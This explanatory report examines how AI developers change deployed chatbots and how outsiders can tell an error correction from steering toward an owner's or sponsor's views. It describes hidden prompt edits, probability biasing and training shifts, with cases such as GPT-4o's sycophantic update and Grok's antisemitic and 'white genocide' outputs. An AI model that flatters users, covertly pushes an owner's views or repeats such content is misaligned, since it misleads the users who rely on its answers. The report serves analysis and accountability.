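# Telling error correction from sponsor-driven steering when AI developers change their models

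## What can be changed in a model after its release, and who can press for it?

AI developers keep changing their chatbots after release, sometimes because an owner, an investor or a government disliked an answer. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a change corrected an error or steered the answers toward the complainant's views. A change is a correction if it brings a model's answers closer to the evidence or to a standard the developer had already stated, and steering if it moves them toward some party's preferred view without either justification. That party is often a sponsor, meaning anyone with power over a developer through ownership, money, purchasing or law.

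A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses billions of numbers called weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Training sets the weights in two stages: pretraining on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and post-training, which shapes how the model answers, when it refuses and how it treats contested subjects. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again, and chatting with it does not change them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that a product combines this fixed model with hidden instructions, filters, search tools and other software, so products built on the same model can behave quite differently. Users talk to this whole combination, called the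 deployed system.

### One question, seven layers

Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, and most governments regard it as Ukrainian. A developer could alter a model's answer to "Is Crimea part of Russia?" in at least seven places. The times below are rough.

| Layer | Alters the weights? | Time and cost of a change | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes | Weeks or months; most of the training bill | A new model name; rarely, the data itself |
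| Post-training | Yes | Hours to days; a small share of the bill | Side effects on unrelated subjects; perhaps a release note |
| System prompt | No | Minutes; almost free | Published or leaked text |
| Retrieved documents | No | Minutes to days; cheap | The sources an answer cites |
| Filters | No | Hours to days; cheap | Refusals and stock messages |
| Routing between models | No | Minutes; cheap | A model label; a change of speed or style |
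| Word probabilities | No | Hours to days; cheap | Nothing in the prompt; possibly the probabilities, where a provider reveals them |

The answer depends first on what people wrote about Crimea in the pretraining text. Governments write a good deal of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one open training collection, 1.64% of the total, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then further pretrained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to political questions were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

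Extra pretraining of that sort is cheap, but redoing the whole stage is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of what it took to build a mid-sized open model: about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining took some 47 of those days, so a developer who wants to respond quickly to a complaint will not start by redoing it.

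A change to the weights is more likely to happen in post-training, which usually has several steps. The developer first collects sample questions with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. Next, people or other models compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more probable. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which they grade the model's answers with a scoring rule and train it to produce more answers like those that scored well. To change the Crimea answer, a developer might write a few dozen new samples, or tell the raters to prefer answers that begin with international law (or with who controls Crimea in practice).

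Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days on post-training, including trial runs at different settings. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model with a budget of roughly €500,000, for which post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 processor hours, or under 2%. Those figures are for post-training from scratch, and a patch to a finished model can take much less.

A narrow change can also shift a model's views on unrelated subjects, though. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with market-friendly answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no party or politician, and passed OpenAI's own screening. The model moved rightward on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects absent from the training set. A matching left-leaning set moved it leftward. On questions designed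 to draw out hard-right views, the right-leaning training raised the model's extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale of 0 to 1, while its accuracy on a standard arithmetic test stayed within a percentage point. A developer's real post-training mixes far more kinds of data than this, but the effect persisted when the experimenters mixed in generic examples. A broad political shift therefore does not by itself show that anybody wanted one, because it may be a side effect of a narrow fix.

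The system prompt is text the operator places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. It might contain a line such as "on territorial disputes, give the position of the United Nations first". *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of these prompts, calls them the main control product teams have over a model and notes that companies rarely publish them. Prompting tends to have a milder effect than training. When Graham and colleagues put five of their economics examples into the system prompt instead of training on them, the model's politics shifted in the same direction but less.

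Much of what the press calls "retraining" is an edit to the system prompt. The companies' own terms also blur the distinction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, list a "Personality System Prompt Update" of January 22, 2026 among the launches of new models. A modified system prompt was also behind three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. An answer that changes overnight is more likely to reflect an edited prompt than nine days of post-training, although a company can prepare new weights in advance and switch to them instantly.

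Many chatbots search the web or a private collection before answering and add what they find to the text the model works from. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tested this on territorial disputes. When they gave a model articles from one country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Whoever chooses the search index therefore has some influence over what a model answers about Crimea. Choosing an index is a routine part of product work. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models that search a dedicated index of medical sources. The answer can also change without any decision by the developer, when the web pages change.

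Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes how they can rewrite or block a prompt. Two services that advertise the same model will behave differently if their filters differ. A stock refusal to a question about Crimea, for example, may come from a filter rather than the model.

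Routing determines which model answers a question. ChatGPT has used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one handling the rest, and it has switched paying users to a smaller model once they reached a usage limit. A developer could route political questions the same way. Routing can also go wrong by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI also unintentionally reduced the reasoning time of one GPT-5.2 setting in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. Neither episode involved politics, so an outsider who notices a change has to consider mistakes as well as sponsors.

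The last place to intervene is the probabilities themselves, after the model has computed them and before the software picks a word. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the adjustment as

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s(w))

where P(w) is the model's own probability for the word w, s(w) is a score for how well the word suits the desired framing, and λ sets the strength. Take the sentence "In 2014 Russia … Crimea", and suppose that the model gives "annexed" a probability of 0.6, "reclaimed" 0.2 and all other words 0.2 between them. A score that triples the weight of "reclaimed" (λ·s of about 1.1) makes the three figures 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. "Annexed" remains possible, nobody has edited a prompt, and the two words now come up equally often.

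Companies already adjust a model's output probabilities at scale to watermark text, which means leaving a statistical mark that identifies it as machine-made. Camargo discusses political or commercial use as a hypothetical and offers no evidence that anyone does it. Related methods alter the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Camargo also proves that no one can tell from outputs alone which layer produced a bias.

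### What a version name fixes

People use the same model in two main ways. Most of the public uses a chat product, such as the ChatGPT website or the Grok tab on X. Programmers use an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. API customers generally write their own system prompt, so edits to the company's chat prompt don't affect them. Most researchers test the API because it is easier to automate.

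A model's answers can differ greatly between its web chat interface and its API. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility, from 0 to 100, of an ethnonationalist claim presented as evolutionary biology. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later, with no new version announced, it gave 70 to 75 nearly every time. Through the API, the average was 24.8 on both occasions. These early rounds were exploratory, and the cause is unconfirmed, though Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts in between. The gap also varies in direction, so researchers can't simply adjust for it. In the same November round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the claim lower on the web than through the API, at about 13 against 35. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026),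 an audit of OpenAI's models, also found dramatic differences between the API and the chat interface.

A model's version name guarantees that only part of the system stays the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a given name in its API never change, whether or not the name includes a date (older ones do). The same page adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The top two rows of the table are therefore fixed for a given name, but the company can still change several of the others.

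OpenAI's model names vary more in whether they refer to a fixed version. The name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company repointed it on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026. OpenAI has also changed models whose names look permanent. On September 25 it repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, and in May it adjusted the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, all without changing the names. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots "lock in a specific version", but the only snapshot it lists is the undated name.

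Developers eventually withdraw even dated versions that stay fixed. OpenAI is due to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The company normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models. Anyone who wants to compare an old model's answers with a new one's must collect the old answers before the shutdown, and so has to guess which questions will matter later.

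Downloadable weights avoid that difficulty, because anyone with a copy can run it years later and the developer can't change it. But most people use such models through a hosting company, which controls every other layer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected unannounced changes among 189 hosted models queried every hour for more than four months. Of these changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, and none affected the 19 models that OpenAI served. The method detects any systematic difference, including those caused by new hardware, so many of the 37 may be innocent. When asked what had happened, two hosts replied that they could not share details.

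### Who can press for a change

A controlling owner has the most direct influence, because it can appoint and dismiss the people who run the company and order an edit to any layer without giving a reason. Investors with smaller stakes exert influence through board seats, votes and, above all, the next round of funding, which matters a great deal to companies that spend more than they earn. Neither has to make its requests public.

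Advertisers can withdraw their spending, or offer more in return for favourable treatment. Camargo describes how paid favourable treatment might work in a chatbot. A hidden policy could make the chatbot slightly more likely to mention one company's product or a competitor's faults, without labelling this as advertising. Large customers can write conditions into their contracts, and governments can use their purchasing to pursue policy. For example, an agency can refuse to buy models whose answers fail some test of neutrality, and a developer that wants the contract may find it simpler to change the model for everyone.

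Governments can also press for changes by requiring a licence or a safety review before a service opens to the public and then delaying approval, or by restricting exports, opening investigations and levying fines. Anyone with a plausible legal claim can sue, such as a person whom a chatbot has defamed, a publisher with a copyright complaint, or a public prosecutor who alleges that a company misled consumers. A suit can have an effect without succeeding, because a developer may settle and adjust a filter rather than go to trial. Statutes, tenders and court filings at least leave public documents, unless the parties settle in confidence, and an outsider can compare their dates with the date of a change.

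Political pressure can influence developers even when nobody makes a demand. Metaxa and Engler argue that companies choose their models' politics according to their leaders' goals and "the prevailing political headwinds". For example, a developer that expects a hostile administration may edit the system prompt before anyone asks.

A government with no power over the developer can also influence a model's answers by publishing text that ends up in its training data. Li and colleagues found that, in English web crawls of the kind used for pretraining, the share of state-media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (They applied 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.) State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. The rise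 in the controlled outlets' share was steepest after mid-2024, mainly because independent outlets had begun to block the crawlers while most controlled outlets had not. Increased official publishing contributed little.

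## What makes a change a correction rather than steering?

A chatbot's answer can fail by the standard of a checkable fact, the developer's own stated rule, or a contested value, and "error" means something different in each case. If a user asks when Russian troops took control of Crimea, anyone can check that the answer is early 2014. If the user asks which country Crimea belongs to, the developer may have a published rule for such questions, such as giving the United Nations' position first, and the answer can follow or break that rule. If the user asks whether Ukraine should give up Crimea in return for peace, checking can't settle the question, because people who agree on all the facts still weigh peace and territory differently.

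The meaning of "correction" is clear for facts. A model that dates the takeover to 2004 is wrong no matter who owns it or who complained, and changing the date to 2014 is a correction. But the word applies to single statements, not to a whole model. In a joint comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, three American campaign groups argue that it makes no more sense to call a model's behaviour as a whole "accurate" than to call a search engine's ranking accurate (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026).

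An answer that breaks a developer's stated rule is wrong if one accepts the rule. Suppose the developer has published the UN-first rule and the model opens with the Kremlin's position. The developer can fairly call this a bug, and someone who dislikes the rule can fairly reply that the fix made the answer worse. If a rule conflicts with the facts, the evidence has to take precedence, since otherwise a developer could make any falsehood count as a correction by writing it into a rule first.

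When values are contested, people disagree about whether there was an error at all. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on its published rules for model behaviour, concedes that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A developer can still commit to a procedure, such as "maximum equal approval", from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Researchers would survey people on each side of an issue, ask whether each answer represents their view fairly, and choose the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of answer A, while 65% and 60% approve of answer B, then B wins because its lowest approval is 60%, compared with 40% for A. Once a developer has adopted the procedure, even people who dislike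 it can check whether an answer follows it.

OpenAI (2025) made similar distinctions in the April 11 version of its Model Spec. The model should answer "Is the Earth flat?" according to the evidence, but give context without taking a side on "Should euthanasia be legal?" It should still plainly condemn violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) similarly asks developers for accuracy about facts and neutrality on most lawful normative issues.

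These aims can conflict. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness gave them a left-leaning slant, so removing a slant may make a model somewhat less accurate. A developer can also change a model's answers without changing either rule, by reclassifying the question. For example, a model that starts to treat an election result as something on which views differ is following the rule for moral questions but misinforming the user.

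### Who asked, and whether they were right

Knowing who complained is useful, and people who suspect steering usually start there, but it doesn't settle whether a change is a correction. A powerful party's complaint can be justified, and a developer can distort a model without outside prompting.

| | Answers moved toward the evidence | Answers moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| **A sponsor asked** | An election authority complains that a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, and the developer fixes the date (an invented case) | Chinese rules require chatbots to avoid forbidden political content, and the chatbots refuse questions about it |
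| **No sponsor is known to have asked** | OpenAI repairs a fault in how GPT-6 Sol handles images | Google tunes Gemini to show a variety of people, and it draws racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers |

The Chinese example compares different models rather than two versions of the same model. Metaxa and Engler report that models like DeepSeek refuse about 33% of questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, a much higher rate than other models. Refusals belong in the right-hand column because a user who asks about a documented event and gets no answer ends up further from the evidence. OpenAI's April 2025 rules also list refusal to engage with controversial topics as one form steering can take.

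Sometimes outsiders can't tell which row a case belongs in. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and at first it contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot soon stopped answering certain political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still debunked other claims of Trump's. The change replaced a true answer with no answer. Some people suspected that the administration had interfered, but the site's staff may have decided on their own that a federal information service shouldn't discuss past elections.

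Interested parties can also improve an answer. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots offered only basic information about his campaign. After he published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, the chatbots connected his history with his policy goals. Lloyd has no power over any developer, so this isn't sponsorship. The answers became fuller, although he had chosen what went into them.

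Selective reporting is the main reason to care who asked for a change. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes that embarrass a government and ten that flatter it, and the government reports only the embarrassing ones. The developer checks each complaint, finds it justified and fixes the answer. All ten changes are corrections and the model is more accurate, but the remaining mistakes all flatter the government. An outsider who knows that the government complained can look for unreported mistakes in its favour.

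### Five tests

The list below is this report's own way of judging particular changes, not an established standard, although others have stated most of its tests for other purposes.

1. Had the developer stated the standard before anyone complained?
2. Is there evidence that the old answer was wrong and the new one is right?
3. Does the developer treat like cases alike?
4. Did the change stay within the scope of the error?
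5. Did the developer disclose the change and give a reason?

A standard set before a complaint arrives prevents a developer from inventing a justification afterwards. OpenAI makes this case for its Model Spec, arguing that public rules help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature" and force any change to be explicit. But a rule as vague as "be balanced" would allow almost any edit, and even a precise rule can favour somebody from the start. Developers also can't write rules for everything, and they don't need a published policy to correct a wrong date for the Crimean takeover.

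To show that a change is a correction, a developer needs evidence that the new answer is right as well as evidence that the old one was wrong. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied small models that choose between answering directly, calling a software tool, asking for clarification and declining. They altered the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-8B, to stop it calling a tool when it should have declined. The intervention changed the model's choice in 52 of 87 such cases, but only 38 of the new choices were right; the other 14 were different mistakes. Tool choice is very different from politics, but a similar problem can arise when a developer announces that its chatbot no longer repeats some falsehood, because the chatbot may now repeat another one or refuse to answer. Evidence helps little with contested values, and it doesn't reveal which mistakes the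 developer never looked for.

Comparing similar cases helps to find uneven treatment. OpenAI's April 2025 rules require the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. For example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies this idea to politics by having a judge compare an assistant's treatment of paired topics, one left-coded and one right-coded, score any asymmetry from 0 to 2, and record which side it favours. Choosing the pairs is difficult. Russia's government likens Crimea's separation from Ukraine to Kosovo's from Serbia, and most Western governments reject the comparison, so an auditor who pairs the two has already taken a position. The method also fails to detect a model that is equally wrong about both sides.

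The scope of a change matters because an overall improvement can hide considerable damage. In another of Li and Li's experiments, an intervention on the model Phi-3.5-mini produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also made 52 of the 93 already correct decisions it touched incorrect. A developer that fixes a date in the history of Crimea doesn't need to change the model's answers about NATO, and if those shift too, an outsider should ask why. But the shift may be accidental, like the side effects that Graham and colleagues found. Steering can also be very narrow, since an edit that protects a single politician might affect almost nothing else.

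Disclosure lets people judge a developer's reason for changing a model. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy under which companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers, which federal law prohibits. In the text that Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces, the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. But disclosing a change doesn't make it a correction, and a company can still give a false or incomplete reason for it.

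A change counts as a correction only if it is backed by a prior standard or evidence of error, so the tests can't be added up into a score. The other tests help show whether a change that meets this requirement might still be steering. When a change concerns a contested value and no rule existed beforehand, outsiders can ask only whether the developer acted even-handedly and openly.

### Two changes that few people blame on an owner

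On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. It praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supported delusions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the harm, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal in training based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI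 released it because users in a small trial liked it and the release process had no test for flattery.

The rollback does well on most of the tests. Two weeks before the update, the Model Spec already had a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic", which required that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. There was plenty of public evidence of the fault. OpenAI restored the same earlier version for everyone and didn't single out any subject or group. The rollback was broader than the error, because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including work on memory and fresher data, but returning to a known version introduced nothing new.

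OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the original update and that its release notes had said too little. It explained the rollback first in a post-mortem that the programmer Simon Willison criticised as "relatively thin", and then in a fuller account that delighted him (Willison, 2025). Outsiders can't confirm what OpenAI wrote about its reward signals, but the rule and the flattery were both public, which is enough to make the rollback a correction.

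The update that OpenAI reversed fits the definition of steering fairly well. It moved answers toward the view of one party, the user, against a stated rule and without evidence. OpenAI says nobody intended this, so steering can happen by accident.

Google's case is less clear. In February 2024, three weeks after launching an image feature in its Gemini chatbot, the company stopped it from producing images of people. Users had asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and got a racially diverse group, and MobileSyrup reported that requests for America's Founding Fathers had also produced non-white figures. The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to account for prompts where a range is clearly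 wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Historians know what the German army looked like, so the images of soldiers can be checked for accuracy. A prompt such as "someone walking a dog" has no factually correct answer, so Google's preference for variety there is a value choice, which some users welcome and others resent. Raghavan wrote that people who specify a type of person or a historical setting should get an accurate picture of what they asked for. But he stated this standard after the complaints, so it can't count as a rule set in advance. He also called for like treatment, writing that Gemini should draw both "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as requested. The pause treated both requests equally, but only because Gemini stopped drawing people.

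The pause was also much broader than the error, though Google disclosed it promptly and gave reasons. Like the interventions that Li and Li studied, it made the model move away from a wrong answer without necessarily reaching the right one. The pause is therefore better described as containment, and whether Google corrected the fault depends on the version that replaced the paused one.

Public anger preceded both changes, and in Gemini's case some of it was political. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, lists Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, among the critics who called Google "woke". Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian minister responsible for information technology, was concerned that Gemini might have violated Indian law. In his explanation, Raghavan thanks users for their feedback and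 mentions no government. But the pictures of soldiers would have been just as wrong even if the minister had forced the pause.

Public anger influences which mistakes a company fixes and how bluntly it fixes them. Google acted quickly on images that people could share and ridicule, whereas a subtly slanted summary of a tax bill might go uncorrected for years. Public feeling also can't replace a standard for judging changes. Users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people and their complaints later helped reverse that change, so both changes would have passed a test of popularity.

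### Two objections

Some people will object that any edit involving values is steering, so there is no real distinction between correction and steering. The best support for this view comes from the three campaign groups. They point out that a model fresh from pretraining is not much use and that post-training always involves human choices about which answers to prefer, so developers have no "unaltered" model to return to. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* adds that a moderate opinion is also a political position, though it holds that developers can approximate neutrality in useful ways.

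This is a good argument against defining steering as a departure from neutral. It doesn't count against comparing a change with the evidence, or with a rule the developer published earlier, because neither comparison requires a neutral model. But a developer could exploit the second comparison by rewriting its rule, retraining the model to match and calling the result a correction. The rule therefore has to be older than the complaint, and a change to the rule deserves the same scrutiny as a change to the model. Where there is neither evidence nor an earlier rule, the objectors are right that the edit is a choice of values.

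Others accept the distinction but deny that owners should be held accountable for steering. They say the owner of a chatbot may change its slant, just as the owner of a newspaper may change its editorial line. American law partly supports this view. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated social media platforms' selection and arrangement of posts as protected expression. The campaign groups extend this reasoning to AI developers. They ask readers to imagine an agency ordering any newspaper that puts an undisclosed ideological aim above accuracy to change its practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. They argue that hardly anyone would regard such an order as ordinary consumer protection.

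But the analogy concerns what a government may forbid. A change can still be steering even if the chatbot's owner has every right to make it. Newspapers are also easier to monitor. All buyers of an edition get the same text, libraries keep it, and reputable papers print a notice when they correct a fact. As Metaxa and Engler stress, a chatbot's answers vary from user to user and often disappear, so readers may be unable to compare this month's answers with last month's.

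The analogy leaves open whether an owner must disclose an edit. In the proposed policy quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC asserts that consumers have "no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort AI outputs. The campaign groups reply that the agency cites no survey to support this, and that developers openly advertise different commitments. For example, xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic has marketed Claude as safe, accurate and secure. That reply seems to help the case for disclosure as much as it hurts it, since a secret edit toward an owner's opinions would break a promise of truth-seeking.

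The groups favour some disclosure. They think a government cannot legally make a company admit to an ideology, but that a duty to publish system prompts might survive in court, because the text already exists and a company can release it without taking sides. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of openness about these prompts. Such a duty would be harder to apply to an edit made in post-training, because there may be no short text to publish. The company would have to describe the purpose of the edit in its own words, which comes close to the kind of statement the groups say no government can demand.

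## What happened when owners and funders disliked a model's answers?

The fullest public record of an owner objecting to a model's answers concerns Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X, which xAI now owns. Elon Musk complains about Grok on X, and xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, although the published text doesn't always match what the chatbot runs on. Snoswell argues in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that Musk's openness makes Grok easier to interpret than its rivals. When another company's chatbot goes wrong, outsiders have to guess whether the cause was its leaders' views, regulators, corporate caution or an accident. Grok's record is long partly because Musk talks about it so much, so it doesn't show that other owners interfere less.

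### Two changes that xAI disowned

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and found that its instructions included a line to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line worked only in part. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which Grok repeated the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of misinformation.

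Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee recently hired from OpenAI, who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". No public evidence contradicts him, though he had an interest in defending the company.

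The edit was steering, no matter who wrote it. It was an instruction to discard sources because of their conclusions, and it protected two named people, one of whom owned the company. xAI said the change was inconsistent with its values. Babuschkin's account also suggests how steering can happen without an order, since an employee who knows what the boss dislikes may try to help.

In the same week, xAI patched another answer about Musk and Trump, after users got Grok to say that both men deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure". That patch also protected the owner, but a developer could reasonably forbid a chatbot to say that anyone deserves execution. A tester would have to ask Grok about other public figures to find out whether xAI had forbidden it for everyone.

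It is less clear what happened after the February reversal. Euronews checked in early March and found that Grok named Musk without hedging. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects retraining or an adjustment to the output probabilities. When someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point". But there is no evidence of an edit, and Grok also searches X and the web, so its answer could have changed because its sources did.

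On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, a photo of a dog or business software. The phrase refers to the claim that white farmers are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Musk has often promoted this claim, and a South African court has rejected it. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said the person had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

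xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording. News reports often say that the company blamed a "rogue employee", as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, does. In VentureBeat's article that phrase comes from Grok, which was replying to a user, while xAI's statement mentions employees only when it promises that they won't be able to bypass review again. A chatbot's account of its own history is poor evidence, since it may be repeating posts it has just found or simply making things up. The same caution applies to a supposed copy of the altered prompt that circulated at the time, because it too came from Grok.

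The day after the first replies, Grok also said it was "skeptical" that six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed this reply to the same unauthorised change. The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified the connection between the change and the Holocaust reply, and later suggested that a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives might have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust.

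Both edits were discovered because they were clumsy. Users found the February instruction by asking Grok what it had been told, and reporters noticed the May one within a day because it affected so many unrelated conversations. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa, and that Grok didn't repeat on request, might have lasted much longer.

### Musk's complaints and the edits of July 2025

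In June and July, Musk's complaints and xAI's changes followed each other closely.

| Date (2025) | What Musk said | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Grok is "parroting legacy media", and he will fix it | No public change at once |
| June 21 | Asks X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train on | Unknown whether it used them |
| July 4 | xAI has improved Grok "significantly" | Changes the prompt over the following days |
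| July 7–8 | | Updates the X bot's code late at night; pauses its replies the next evening |
| July 9 | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Launches Grok 4 |
| July 11 | | Tells Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media |
| July 13 | The internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense | Says that a fix to Grok 4's underlying model is in the works |
| July 15 | | Brings back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers; tells Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's views |

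The June complaint was about Grok's answer that political violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that several studies support that answer. Musk's phrase "parroting legacy media" describes the answer's source, but an answer that comes from a newspaper can still be true. His appeal for training material also shows why a label like "factually true" isn't enough. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and that Michelle Obama is a man, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

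Over the July 4 weekend, or on the following Monday by one account, xAI added two lines to Grok's public prompt. They told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated. The prompt from two months earlier had already warned against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, but Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, considered the new version more aggressive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports Hansen's comparison and adds that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the edits.

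The condition about substantiation means these lines are not plain orders to lie. But they address only excessive trust in the media and excessive politeness toward one set of sensibilities. A general rule for correcting mistakes would also have covered misplaced trust in, say, viral posts on X. xAI's stated standard, to be "maximally truth-seeking", is too vague to tell whether the edits followed it.

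In the case where a new answer most closely matched a complaint, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got "misinformation and disinformation". According to WUSF (2025), Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which he has long warned about. The question has no correct answer to restore. Musk rejected one contestable opinion and Grok then gave his, so the change fits the definition of steering. The one weakness in the evidence is that it consists of two answers from a chatbot whose answers vary. Repeated runs before and after the change would have been better.

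### The antisemitic posts and the faulty code path

On July 8, Grok's account on X made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". That day xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Many observers thought the line was the cause, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from it.

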